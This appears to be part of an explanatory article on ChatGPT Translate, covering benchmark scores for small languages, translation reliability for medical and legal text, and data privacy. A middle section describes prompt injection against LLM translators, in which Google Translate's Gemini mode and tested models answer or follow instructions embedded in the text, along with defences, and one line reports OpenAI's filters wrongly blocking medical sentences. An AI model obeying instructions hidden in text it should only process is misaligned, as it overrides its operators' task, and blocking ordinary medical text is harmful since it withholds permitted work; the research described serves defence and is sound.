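GPT-5 scored 0.50 in Quechua, which corresponds to an average rating of 3, so a typical hard sentence kept its core meaning but lost something substantial. Across all models and languages, scores tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86 between the score and the logarithm of that share.

Maltese is the main exception. It has about the same share of web pages as Kinyarwanda and far fewer speakers, but GPT-5 did as well in Maltese as in German, so the number of speakers is evidently a poor guide to how well ChatGPT handles a language. To explain the Maltese result, Burkert and colleagues point to the language's official status in the European Union, which has produced a large supply of careful translations.

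Reasoning improved the average score in all 27 comparisons that Burkert and colleagues made, unlike in the Oslo study. For GPT-5.5, it made no real difference in German or Maltese but raised the Quechua score from 0.38 to 0.64. For a small language, a ChatGPT conversation with a reasoning model would therefore have been a better choice than the Translate page, which probably did little or no reasoning.

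A round-trip score can be too high because nobody checks the Quechua text. If a model translates "it's raining cats and dogs" into Quechua word for word, the idiom may well reappear intact in the English and get full marks, though a Quechua speaker would be baffled. A model can also choose the wrong Quechua word and then translate it back into the right English one. The judges also don't consider whether the translation was polite or natural.

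The score can also be too harsh. Finnish has one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so a good Finnish translation of a sentence about a man and a woman can become unclear about who did what when it is translated back. This may partly explain why Finnish scores so far below Icelandic, despite having ten times its share of web pages. Indonesian also uses one pronoun for both, and GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored only 0.62 in that language.

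Burkert and colleagues checked the LLM judges against three professional linguists, who rated 300 of the round trips. The linguists' average rating correlated with the LLMs' average at 0.78, slightly higher than the linguists' agreement with one another. But the linguists also saw only the English, so this confirms that the LLMs compare English sentences well but doesn't test the translations in between.

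M-GATE's other test measures whether a model can tell if a sentence in a given language contains a grammatical error. This matters to anyone who might ask ChatGPT to check its own translation. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scored 0.90 on ordinary errors but 0.18 on sentences that linguists had chosen because they fooled other models. Most models were more likely to miss an error than to report one that wasn't there.

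### Small languages in Google Translate and ChatGPT

M-GATE has no results for Google Translate, so a low score there doesn't mean Google would do better. The pandemic study by Bansal and colleagues is the most useful direct comparison. They ran Google Translate and Microsoft Translator in May and June 2026, and also tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model the page could have used in January.

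Google scored highest for most languages, both into and out of English. GPT-5.4 was competitive mainly when translating from English into widely used languages such as Spanish and Arabic, and came first in about half of them. Bansal and colleagues found that LLMs were uncompetitive overall in low-resource languages.

There were exceptions. GPT-5.4 was the best system for translating into Burmese and Kinyarwanda, so Kinyarwanda's mediocre M-GATE score reflects how hard the language is for every system. Both GPT-5.4 models also beat Google and Microsoft when translating Ethiopian Tigrinya into English. Microsoft did best in Lingala, a major language of the Congo, leading by 28 BLEU points when translating from English.

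The scoring may have favoured Google somewhat. Bansal and colleagues had to rely on BLEU and a similar measure because COMET does not properly cover many of these languages. In tests by Shang and colleagues, GPT-5 did worse against Google on this kind of score than on COMET. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some of the medical sentences, which the researchers then scored as blank. These problems may explain a narrow Google lead in this study, but they are unlikely to explain a wide one in a low-resource language.

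Nearly every system translated into English better than out of it, and the difference was largest for small languages. ChatGPT is therefore more reliable for reading a letter in Tigrinya than for writing the reply.

OpenAI's models have improved a lot. *Nsanku* describes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT did worse than conventional translation systems in 84.1% of 204 languages, and beat NLLB in only 6% of the low-resource ones. In M-GATE, the average score for the ten smallest languages rises from 0.33 for the oldest models to 0.51 for the newest, and the best models reach about 0.74. Scores for large languages rose by only 0.03 over the same period because they had much less room to improve. M-GATE's newest models date from June 2026, so it does not yet cover the GPT-6 models ChatGPT began using in October.

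## Why does it sometimes answer a text instead of translating it?

In January 2026, PhoneArena pasted one of its own headlines into ChatGPT Translate and asked for Spanish, but got something like an answer to a question. The page translated some other phrases, but several more attempts produced what looked like chatbot replies. The Decoder sometimes got requests for clarification that it had no way to answer.

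Both failures most likely have the same cause. The model receives the instruction to translate and the visitor's text together, and it sometimes treats the text as a request. Visitors who can read the target language will notice at once, but someone who knows no Spanish could send a Spanish hotel an answer instead of the question they meant to ask.

### Instruction and source text in one stream

Chat services put special markers between the system prompt and the source text, but an LLM processes these markers as tokens in the same sequence as the text. Nothing in the program prevents the model from acting on the source text, so the model relies only on what it learned in training about how to respond to text in each position.

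That training mostly hinders a chatbot when it translates. ChatGPT's models have learned from many conversations in which the user's message is a request and the right response is to carry it out. Text entered on a translation page may look exactly like one of those requests, but the model has to translate it without acting on it.

Suppose a visitor wants "What is the capital of Australia?" in Spanish. The model reads an instruction to translate into Spanish, followed by the question. There are two natural ways to continue:

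| Continuation | Spanish output | Invented probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "¿Cuál es la capital de Australia?" | 0.98 for "¿" |
| Answer | "La capital de Australia es Canberra." | 0.02 for "La" |

Spanish questions open with an upside-down question mark, so the first token practically decides whether the model translates the question or answers it. After "La", the most probable continuation is the rest of the answer. If the model picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, it will translate this question correctly 98% of the time. But a visitor who translates 50 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer instead of a translation.

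The model can ask for clarification for the same reason. "Which of these phones should you buy?" is a normal headline, but a chatbot that received it as a message would reasonably ask which phones. The page also translates while the visitor is typing, so the model may receive half a sentence and reply that it doesn't understand.

An unclear instruction can also make a model reply instead of translating. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), researchers scrambled the spelling of translation instructions until people could hardly read them. The models sometimes returned a request for clarification or an error message instead of a translation. In other cases they translated using little more than the names of the two languages and the source sentence.

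### Why an NMT system seldom answers

An NMT system's training data pairs a question in English with the same question in Spanish, so the system is very unlikely to give the answer "La capital de Australia es Canberra" a high probability. It might still produce an answer if the data wrongly paired some questions with their answers, but this should be rare.

For *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) translated several hundred questions into other languages. They used mBART-50, a model trained specifically for translation, because it has no tendency to answer questions instead of translating them.

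### Google Translate had the same problem

Google Translate began to show this weakness after Google added an LLM. By February 2026 it had a Classic mode and an Advanced mode, which was built on the Gemini improvements of the previous December. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on 9 February that users could get Advanced mode to answer questions by adding an instruction to the text. This didn't happen in Classic mode. Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* added that the problem mostly affected certain languages, such as Chinese and Japanese. Google had not commented publicly.

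This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to process. Google's users triggered it on purpose, mostly out of curiosity, and Android Central saw no real harm in it. OpenAI's page failed when PhoneArena pasted in an ordinary headline, so on that evidence it had the worse problem.

It is hard to tell how often Google's tool failed. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes tests from 7 February in which the tool answered one question, instead of translating it, only about half the time. By 10 February, some commenters could still reproduce the behaviour and others could not. Several suspected that Google was serving different systems to different visitors, or different ones to computers and phones. If so, people could fail to reproduce the problem even if Google hadn't fixed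 it.

### The experiments of 2024

Sun and Miceli-Barone had studied this weakness two years earlier, with much older models. They took 817 English questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully, and made German, French, Romanian and Russian versions. Each model had to translate the questions twice, once as plain questions and once with an added instruction to answer the question instead of translating it. The models ranged from 61 million to 175 billion parameters and included OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2.

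The researchers first had to find a way to count the failures. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, turned out to be misleading, as one of their examples shows:

| Version | Text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" | |
| Correct translation | "What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness?" | 23 |
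| Answer | "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive." | 39 |

The answer scores higher because it repeats six words in a row from the reference. The standard formula also puts the answer ahead, but by a much smaller margin, about 45 to 44, so the researchers presumably used a different variant. A company that monitored its translator with BLEU alone could miss this kind of failure.

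Sun and Miceli-Barone instead checked whether the output ended with a question mark. This crude check wrongly counted it as a success when some Llama 2 models in their study repeated the English question instead of translating it.

Larger models generally did better with plain questions, but not always once the instruction was added. When GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT translated from English into German and French, the middle-sized models did best and the largest did much worse. This is likely because larger models are better at following instructions, including those they are supposed to translate.

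Size alone doesn't explain this drop, though, because two later OpenAI models as large as the biggest GPT-3 did not show it. Llama 2 also got worse with size when the prompt contained only a request to translate, but adding one example translation prevented this.

The models were also more likely to fail when the question was in English. For Russian questions translated into English, 90% of the outputs passed the check, compared with 71% for English questions translated into Russian. With the added instruction, those rates fell to 76% and 51%. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question distracts models more when it is in their strongest language. These models were probably also worse at writing Russian than English, so some of the gap may come from bad translations rather than from answering the question.

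The same two researchers then tested the entries in WMT's 2024 translation contest. In Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, a small OpenAI model judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. This is how often it chose "answer":

| Type of system | Plain question | With an instruction to answer |
|---|---|---|
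| General LLMs | 6% | 46% |
| LLMs with extra training on translation | 6% | 26% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% |

The figures for plain questions are probably too high. Almost every output from the online services ended with a question mark, so most of their 7% must be the judge's mistakes. For general LLMs, 98% of outputs ended with one. Plain questions therefore caused little trouble, though the four example translations in the prompt may have helped the general LLMs.

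The systems differed much more clearly with the added instruction. Extra training on translation nearly halved the share of answers, and the online services did better still. With more elaborate attacks, the judge counted about a third of the online services' outputs as answers, although over 80% of them still ended with a question mark. The services may really have failed, or the complicated inputs may have confused the judge.

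### How current models do

By 2025, some general LLMs had become as resistant as dedicated services. Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues (2025), in *Command A Translate*, used the same 817 English questions, each with an instruction to answer, and had a range of systems translate them into 20 languages. The table gives the share of outputs without a final question mark, which they counted as failures:

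| System | Failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2% |
| Cohere's Command A Translate | 0.3% |
| DeepL Pro | 0.6% |
| Google Translate | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 29.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 35.5% |

The averages combine very different results for different languages. DeepSeek V3 failed on 96.9% of the questions when translating into German and on 0.2% when translating into Arabic. Google Translate's worst result was 9.8% in Korean. Some of those Korean failures may be good translations that lack a question mark, because Korean verb endings can already show that a sentence is a question. Google Translate was also tested before it added Gemini in December 2025, so its scores don't cover the Advanced mode.

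GPT-5 translated nearly everything in this test, even when given an instruction to do something else. If the page ran on GPT-5, that is hard to reconcile with what PhoneArena saw. One possible reason for the difference is that Kocmi and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at length before it answered, which the page probably did not. Their prompt also told the models to translate "and do nothing else", while OpenAI's instruction may have been weaker. Or the page may have used a smaller model.

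The question-mark check could also have missed some failures. A request for clarification usually ends with a question mark, so the failure that The Decoder saw would count as a correct translation.

A 2026 test lends some support to the idea of a smaller model. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, gave models two conflicting instructions from sources with different priority. The system prompt ranks above the user's message, which in turn ranks above the output of a tool such as a web search. In one of four kinds of task, the higher instruction asked for a translation of a passage and the lower one asked a question about it. The researchers scored each model with and without the conflict:

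$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\text{score with the conflicting instruction}}{\text{score without it}}$$

Averaged over all four task types and six languages, GPT-5 kept about 97% of its score, GPT-5-mini 88%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 61%, and the small Chinese model Qwen3-30B only 21%. If the page ran on a "mini" model for speed, it would likely fail more often, though 88% is still far more than most of the other models kept.

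Claude's score is low here, although an earlier Claude did as well as GPT-5 in the Cohere test. The two tests measure different things. In the Cohere test, one message contained both the request to translate and the text. Many of the conflicts in the newer test were between a system prompt and a user, and a model that generally follows its user's requests will often follow them over the system prompt. A translation service creates the same conflict if it puts its instruction in the system prompt and the visitor's text in the user's message, but where OpenAI put them is unknown.

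Moon and colleagues also found that lower-priority instructions were hardest to override when they were in English. This was true of four of the five models they compared in detail besides GPT-5. The result fits the 2024 finding about English questions, and it is a problem for a translation page whose visitors often paste in English text.

### What can be done about it

The simplest remedy is to mark off the source text, for example by putting it between tags and telling the model to translate everything inside them. This makes the boundary clearer, but the tags are only more tokens, and the model still has to learn to treat what they enclose as text to translate. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) found that a written reminder of which instructions take priority helped only to a limited extent on its own. The reminder worked better when combined with a method that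 adjusts the model as it runs.

The layout of the prompt matters too. Kocmi and colleagues moved their instruction from after the source text to before it because some systems might have taken it for part of the text to be translated. They also blame more complex instructions for the higher failure rate of their multi-stage version of Command A Translate. It used the same model but failed on 4.8% of the questions instead of 0.3%, and on more than half of those to be translated into Korean.

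The evidence is strongest for training. In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a system prompt telling them to list the verbs in a text and a user message asking for a Spanish translation. GPT-4o scored 90.0 without the conflicting instructions and 77.2 with them, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 89.1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o probably did better because OpenAI trained it on which instructions take priority. Outsiders can't test this directly because OpenAI doesn't publish versions of its models without that training.

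Kocmi and colleagues trained Cohere's 2026 translation model, North Small Translate, on thousands of variants of the translation instruction in many languages, and put some of the texts to be translated inside tags. They varied the instruction because they found that a fixed one made the model depend too much on its exact wording. Their main results no longer include a test for answering instead of translating, so it is unclear how much this helped.

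Training is unlikely to remove the problem completely. A model has to understand an instruction to translate it well, and the LessWrong post argues that training a model for translation does not firmly separate understanding an instruction from following it. But GPT-5's 0.2% failure rate shows that the problem can become very rare, at least on one well-known attack that developers could have trained against.

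A service can also check the output before showing it. One check is whether a source text that ends with a question mark has a translation that does too, as it usually should. If the target language is Spanish, a language detector will catch a reply in English but not one in Spanish. An LLM judge can catch either kind of reply, but it takes time and raises false alarms. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 outputs are answers, and the judge catches both but also wrongly flags 6% of the rest. It will flag about 62 outputs, of which 60 are good translations. A service could still use such a judge if a flag only triggered a second attempt, since a needless retry does little harm.

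The last option is to fall back on an NMT system, as Google's users could do by switching to Classic mode. Reports from February 2026 agree that this worked. The strong results of the online services in 2024 also suggest that it would, although their makers didn't disclose how they were built. However, the user loses the better handling of idioms that Google added Gemini to provide. A service could avoid most of that loss by using the LLM by default and switching to the NMT system only when a check fails. OpenAI's page offered no way to switch to an NMT system, so a visitor who got an answer had to rephrase the text, or go to ChatGPT and explain that they wanted a translation.

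## When can a reader rely on the translation?

An unchecked translation is good enough when a mistake would do little harm or soon be noticed, as with a menu or a message to a friend who can ask what it means. It is a poor basis for taking medicine or signing a lease, because the person who needs the translation usually can't tell whether it is right.

### Errors that read well

Suppose a nurse who knows no Spanish uses a program to translate a clinic's instruction, "Do not stop taking the tablets when you feel better", for a patient with an infection.

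| Version | Spanish text |
|---|---|
| Correct | "No deje de tomar las pastillas cuando se sienta mejor." |
| Wrong | "Deje de tomar las pastillas cuando se sienta mejor." |

The wrong version is missing only the first word, but a patient who follows it will stop taking the tablets when they feel better, and the infection might then return. Neither the nurse nor the patient has any reason to doubt the translation, because it is good Spanish, the nurse can't read it, and the patient hasn't seen the English.

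The same thing can happen to someone reading a foreign text translated into their own language. If a program leaves a clause out of a lease, the English version may still read smoothly. With older translation programs, readers could at least take the clumsy grammar as a sign to be careful. An LLM writes whatever is likely to come next, so its text flows whether or not it matches the source. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) warns that the most likely next words are sometimes not the most factually accurate ones.

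A wrong term can be even harder to notice than a missing word. In an English contract, "consideration" means what each side gives in return for the other's promise. If a translation used the everyday word for careful thought instead, only a lawyer would notice.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect two weeks before the translation page opened, require users to evaluate the output before they use or share it, "using human review as appropriate", and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. The nurse can't evaluate the output without help. Yet according to Slator, OpenAI promoted the page for finding clear wording where safety matters.

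The terms also forbid users to present ChatGPT's output as a person's work, so a user may not pass off its translation of a birth certificate as a human translator's. They limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A visitor to a free page could therefore recover at most $100, as far as local law allows such a limit. Separate terms apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

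### Patient instructions and contracts

*A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* reports how often the two tools mistranslated instructions for patients. The two English documents had 132 sentences between them. These are the shares of sentences that each tool translated incorrectly:

| Target language | ChatGPT | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.8% | 18.1% |
| Russian | 35.6% | 41.6% |
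| Vietnamese | 24.2% | 10.6% |

ChatGPT got about five Spanish sentences wrong and Google about 24. In Vietnamese, ChatGPT got about 32 wrong and Google 14. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in Russian could easily be. Someone who chose a tool for Vietnamese based on the Spanish results would have chosen the worse one.

Even the lowest of these error rates is worrying for a medical text. If 3.8% of sentences are wrong and the errors fall at random, a leaflet of 20 sentences has a 54% chance of containing at least one error. Many of those errors might be harmless. The researchers thought ChatGPT showed promise in Spanish but was unreliable without human involvement, and they advised against using it alone for Russian or Vietnamese.

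The study appears to date from 2024, so the percentages probably don't describe either tool now. In 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested much newer models, also on medical text (sentences about the pandemic), but they scored the translations with automatic metrics. A clinic can use those scores to rank the tools but not to estimate how many sentences would mislead a patient.

The evidence is weaker for contracts. *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Human vs. AI Translation* (Altakhaineh, Alghathian and Jarrah, 2025) compared GPT-4's Arabic translations of 20,000 words of English contracts and agreements with translations by certified professionals. The documents were of the kind that reach Jordanian courts, and many came from actual cases. One of the three researchers, a legal scholar, judged both sets of translations on legal terminology, clarity and fit with Arabic legal practice. The human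 translations were significantly better on all three.

That result is plausible, because legal terms often belong to one country's law and have no exact equivalent elsewhere. But the comparison favoured the professionals. The courts had already approved their translations, and the study used them as the benchmark, so ChatGPT could lose marks wherever its wording differed. A single lawyer from the research team did the marking, so the study doesn't show how much another lawyer would have disagreed. It also tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

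Altakhaineh and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Ding that compared ChatGPT with four NMT systems on English and Chinese legal texts. All five were satisfactory from Chinese into English. None was acceptable from English into Chinese, and ChatGPT made more errors, and more severe ones, than the NMT systems.

*Can ChatGPT Translate Like a Pro?*, a pilot study of English and Malay, proposes judging AI translation by the criteria human translators face when they seek professional certification. This is a stricter test than most researchers have used, and it is more relevant to a hospital or a court than which of two programs scores higher.

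### Galen's drug recipes

The most careful of these studies, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two works by Galen, a second-century Greek physician who wrote on medicine and philosophy. It did not test OpenAI's page, which may have run on GPT-5.

One work, *On Mixtures*, explains a theory of the body and has two recent English translations. The other, a huge collection of recipes for plasters and other remedies, had no English translation. The researchers took ten passages of about 215 words from each. At least two experts marked the errors in every translation without knowing which model had produced it, then met to settle their disagreements.

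They scored each passage with a version of MQM error marking, adjusted for the length of the passage:

$$\text{score} = 100 - 100 \times \frac{\text{minor} + 5 \times \text{major} + 25 \times \text{critical}}{\text{number of words}}$$

A 215-word passage with one critical error and no others scores 88. The researchers treated scores of 87 or higher as good enough to convey the gist, so this passage would pass. They therefore also rated the translations under a second rule, in which one critical error fails the whole passage. They consider this the right standard for people who can't check a translation against the source, a group that includes most visitors to a translation page.

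| Model | *On Mixtures*, average score | Failed, second rule | Drug recipes, average score | Failed, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3 | 3 of 10 | 74.9 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 | 0 of 10 | 81.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 1 of 10 | 83.4 | 5 of 10 |

The results were more uneven than the averages suggest. GPT-5 had the lowest average on the drug recipes, but four of its ten translations scored 95 or more, a higher count than either of the other models achieved. The other six failed. A reader who checked only one of the four would have trusted the rest far too much.

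Two passages full of ingredient names account for much of the drug recipes' lower score. On one, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors and scored zero, while Claude scored 22 and Gemini 66. Without those two passages, the three models' average score on the drug recipes rises from 79.9 to 91.4, within four points of their average on *On Mixtures*.

About three quarters of the errors in the drug recipes concerned terminology, and only 5 of 265 were omissions. Zainaldin and colleagues measured how rare each passage's terms were in a large collection of Greek texts, and found a correlation of −0.97 between rarity and quality. With so few passages, two very poor translations can produce most of that correlation, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But it is reasonable to think that rare terms lower quality, because a model that has hardly ever seen a word has little basis for translating it and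 will still write something that fits the sentence.

Specialists disagree about what some of the words mean, such as "chalkanthos", a copper compound. A human translator would normally add a note saying so. A translation box returns a single English word, so the reader doesn't learn that the meaning is disputed.

The researchers tested only Galen, but they suggest that word frequency could also flag risky passages in other specialised fields and in other languages with little digital text. A reader can already apply a rough version of this idea by checking a page of drug ingredients or machine parts more carefully than a page of explanation, even within the same manual.

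The good results for *On Mixtures* may also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the published translations could have been in their training data. Even after the researchers set aside the three hardest drug passages, BLEU (overlap in wording with human translations) was 47% lower for the recipes than for *On Mixtures*, although the experts' scores were only about two points apart. This is consistent with the models having memorized published phrasing, but doesn't prove it. Someone who tests a translation tool on a famous novel may therefore get a better result than they would with a private letter.

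### Checking a translation without knowing the language

A reader can make some checks without knowing the other language. Names, dates, doses and sums of money should appear in both texts, and the translation of a long document should have about as many paragraphs as the original. These checks can reveal a lost section or a misplaced decimal point, but they would not have shown the nurse that "No" was missing.

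Translating the wrong Spanish sentence back into English would have produced "Stop taking the tablets when you feel better", and the nurse would have seen the problem at once. The second translation should come from a different tool, or at least a new conversation, so that the program can't copy the original English from the same chat.

But a sentence can come back intact even if the first translation was bad. The round trips that Burkert and colleagues used to score models have the same weakness. Errors of tone, for example, can disappear. French "tu" and "vous" both come back as "you", so the check can't show whether a letter to a customer is too familiar. It can also make a good translation look wrong if the second translation adds a mistake.

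Translating a text back into its original language mainly helps the person sending it. Someone who can't read Spanish could translate the English version of a Spanish lease back into Spanish, but couldn't read either Spanish text to compare them.

Asking ChatGPT to explain its translation works whether the user is translating into or out of their own language. The most useful questions are narrow, such as which words in the source have more than one meaning and which meaning the translation uses. The answer might show that ChatGPT took "bank" for a riverside when the writer meant a lender. The user can do this check without knowing the other language, as long as they know what the text is supposed to be about.

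Asking "Is this translation correct?" is much less useful, because a model that misread a term may misread it again and produce a fluent justification for the error. In tests by Burkert and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, models missed the harder grammatical errors and tended to overrate translations, which gives some reason to doubt their answers. Neither test measured whether an explanation helps someone who can't read the language, so the case for asking for one is based more on how the models work than on trials with users.

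Comparing two tools catches errors that only one of them makes, but it can miss errors they share, and models tend to fail on the same texts. In the Galen results, the three models failed on 60%, 60% and 50% of the drug passages under the stricter rule. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together on about two passages in ten (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5), but they failed together on at least four in ten.

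The comparison is still useful because three models can fail in different ways, and disagreement is a warning. Agreement is a weaker signal, especially for rare terms. Two good translations also often use different words, and a user who can't read them won't know which differences matter. Translating both back into English helps, as does asking ChatGPT what the difference means.

A person who reads both languages can catch all of these errors if they also see the source text. A friend who sees only the Spanish leaflet can say that it sounds natural, but would have no reason to suspect that the "No" is missing. Even a fluent speaker may not know the right legal or medical term. The judges in the Galen study had to know ancient medicine as well as Greek, and they still had to meet to settle their differences.

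Linguists at the Minnesota state translation office check every draft from ChatGPT, and the office feeds their corrections back into its system each week. OpenAI Academy, which is OpenAI's own account of a customer here, reports that this raised accuracy in Somali from about 90% to 94–95%, and that the office estimates it saves the state $120,000 to $140,000 a month. If "accuracy" refers to sentences, about one in 20 still needs correcting. A linguist can easily fix these errors, but they are a real danger to a resident who receives the draft unchecked.

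### What happens to the text that people paste in

Texts that need careful translation, such as medical letters and contracts, are often private, and comparing two tools means giving the text to two companies.

Storyboard18's *How to use ChatGPT Translate* noted that visitors could use OpenAI's page without logging in, but that did not make their text private. The page translated as they typed, so a pasted letter presumably went to OpenAI at once. On ChatGPT's home page in September 2026, OpenAI told visitors without an account that it may review their chats and use them to improve its models.

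OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. People without an account can turn it off too, but ChatGPT saves the choice only in that browser, so they have to do it again on another device. The instructions don't mention the translation page, so a cautious reader would assume that the same rules covered text typed there.

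Even if a user turns off training, authorised OpenAI staff and outside contractors may look at the text to investigate abuse or a security problem, to help a user who asks for support, or to deal with legal matters. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want it to review or use.

Even after a user opts out, rating a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Someone who gives a thumbs down to a bad translation of an employment contract may therefore be allowing OpenAI to train on the contract.

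DeepL distinguishes more sharply between free and paid use. Under its *Privacy Policy* as of January 2026, the company keeps texts from its free translator for a limited time and trains its systems on them. Free users may not enter any personal data, so translating a letter that names a patient would break the rules. Paying customers may enter personal data if they have a legal basis.

| Service | Does the company train on the text? | How long does it keep the text? |
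|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Yes, unless the user turns this off | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | No | Up to 30 days |
| DeepL, free | Yes | For a limited period |
| DeepL Pro | No | Until it has delivered the translation |

A temporary chat, a ChatGPT conversation that stays out of the user's history, is the safest free option in the table. But OpenAI's style presets opened an ordinary chat, so a visitor who wanted this protection had to start a temporary one and paste the text in again. By default, OpenAI also doesn't train on text from its business plans or its API, the service for outside developers. DeepL Pro customers who use the "saved translations" feature keep their texts in their accounts for longer.

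Google's app automatically saves signed-in users' translations to their Google accounts, according to Google's *Find & manage Translate history* as of April 2025. Users who don't want this have to sign out, after which the app shows only the history on the phone. Google Cloud promises not to train its translation features on text that customers send through its paid service for developers, but this promise may not cover people who use the free app.

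The easiest precaution for a private text is to replace names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders before pasting it in. The translation seldom depends on these details, and the user can put them back afterwards. Placeholders give less protection when a contract's terms are themselves secret, or when a medical history is unusual enough to identify the patient.

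## Why did OpenAI build it, and has it become a rival to Google Translate?

OpenAI gave no reason for the page when it opened. It was most likely a cheap way to reach people looking for a translator and bring some of them into ChatGPT. Nothing suggests the page took many users from Google Translate. ChatGPT as a whole is more of a competitor, and was one before the page existed.

### Why a separate page?

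OpenAI came closest to explaining why it built the page in a statement at the end of January, quoted in The Mainstream's *OpenAI officially unveils ChatGPT Translate to boost language access and localisation* (2026). The company said that ChatGPT had always been great at languages and that "ChatGPT Translate highlights this capability, which we're working to make even better". So the page was meant to show something the chatbot could already do. "This capability" means ChatGPT's ability to translate, which OpenAI could improve without changing the page again. The statement therefore doesn't confirm The Mainstream's interpretation that OpenAI would keep developing the page.

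The statement doesn't explain why translation needed its own page. The Decoder concluded from the style presets that the page was mainly a gateway to the chatbot. OpenAI had good reason to want one, because it earns nothing from a visitor who translates a sentence and leaves, whereas someone who continues in ChatGPT may open an account, pay for a subscription or see an advertisement. In April 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to users of its free and low-cost plans in Australia, New Zealand and Canada.

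The lack of promotion inside ChatGPT that Thurrott noticed is consistent with the gateway explanation, since a gateway is meant to attract people who don't yet use ChatGPT, and those who do can ask it for a translation. A stronger objection to that explanation is that the presets may lead to ChatGPT only because restyling needs a larger model. Only OpenAI knows how many visitors pressed a preset and kept using ChatGPT.

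A gateway only works if people find it, and many people who need a translator start with a search engine. The page had its own address and a long advertising text under the boxes, and companies often build pages this way when they want search engines to list them. OpenAI certainly thinks about search visitors, since in September 2026 the code of its ChatGPT home page included a list of search terms with misspellings such as "chat gbt" and "chap gpt". The list is only weak evidence about the translation page, however, because every term is about AI or the chatbot rather than translation.

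The search explanation could account for why the page mentioned photos at launch when its text box accepted only typing. OpenAI may have wanted to attract people searching for a way to translate a photo, or it may have released the product before it was ready. Figures on how visitors reached the page would help to distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published any.

SiliconANGLE favoured the explanation that the page was unfinished, and thought OpenAI might relaunch it later with more features, much as the company had first tested its search engine, SearchGPT, in public. Later evidence gives this little support. OpenAI's announcement two weeks later came with more languages but no new kinds of input, and no relaunch has come to light. The comparison with SearchGPT is also loose, because OpenAI eventually moved that tool into ChatGPT, whereas ChatGPT could already translate.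 The page may still have been an experiment to see whether people wanted a simpler interface, but this is hard to test because such an experiment could end without any visible result.

SiliconANGLE also described the page as part of a series of additions to ChatGPT. Since the start of 2025, OpenAI had added shopping features, a web browser, and a study mode with hints and quizzes, and it released a tool for health questions the week before the translation page. If the company was adapting ChatGPT to one everyday use after another, translation was an obvious choice that needed no special reason. The study mode may be the most similar of these, because OpenAI advertised the translation page to language students too.

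### How much people already translated in ChatGPT

Slator saw the page as a response to growing demand for translation by LLMs, and OpenAI had unusually good data on that demand. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to sort about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts into 24 kinds of request, without any person reading them. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI. Translation made up 4.5% of the messages. It ranked third among the five kinds of writing task, behind editing text the user supplied and personal writing such as emails, and ahead of summaries and fiction.

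People were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, and translation's 4.5% share would be about 118 million. The true figure for that month was probably nearer 100 million, because the 4.5% is an average over roughly a year in which writing tasks of all kinds fell from 36% of messages to 24%. But total messages grew almost sixfold over about the same period, so writing requests, presumably including translation, roughly quadrupled.

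These are counts of messages, so someone who asks for a translation and then a less formal version counts twice. Chatterji and colleagues also left out business customers, people under 18 and people without an account. Even so, translation was clearly common enough to deserve OpenAI's attention.

Demand alone doesn't explain the page, because people were already translating with ChatGPT without it. A separate page makes most sense for people who weren't yet using ChatGPT to translate. That fits the gateway explanation well, but it would also fit OpenAI simply wanting to win users from Google.

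### How many people used the page

There appears to be no published count of visits to ChatGPT Translate. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, put visits to the whole of chatgpt.com at 5.7 billion a month, up from 2.6 billion a year earlier. Totals like this include visits to the translation page but don't show how many there were. The page would have had 5.7 million visits a month if it received one in 1,000 of the site's visits, or 57,000 if it received one in 100,000, and the public figures don't make either more likely.

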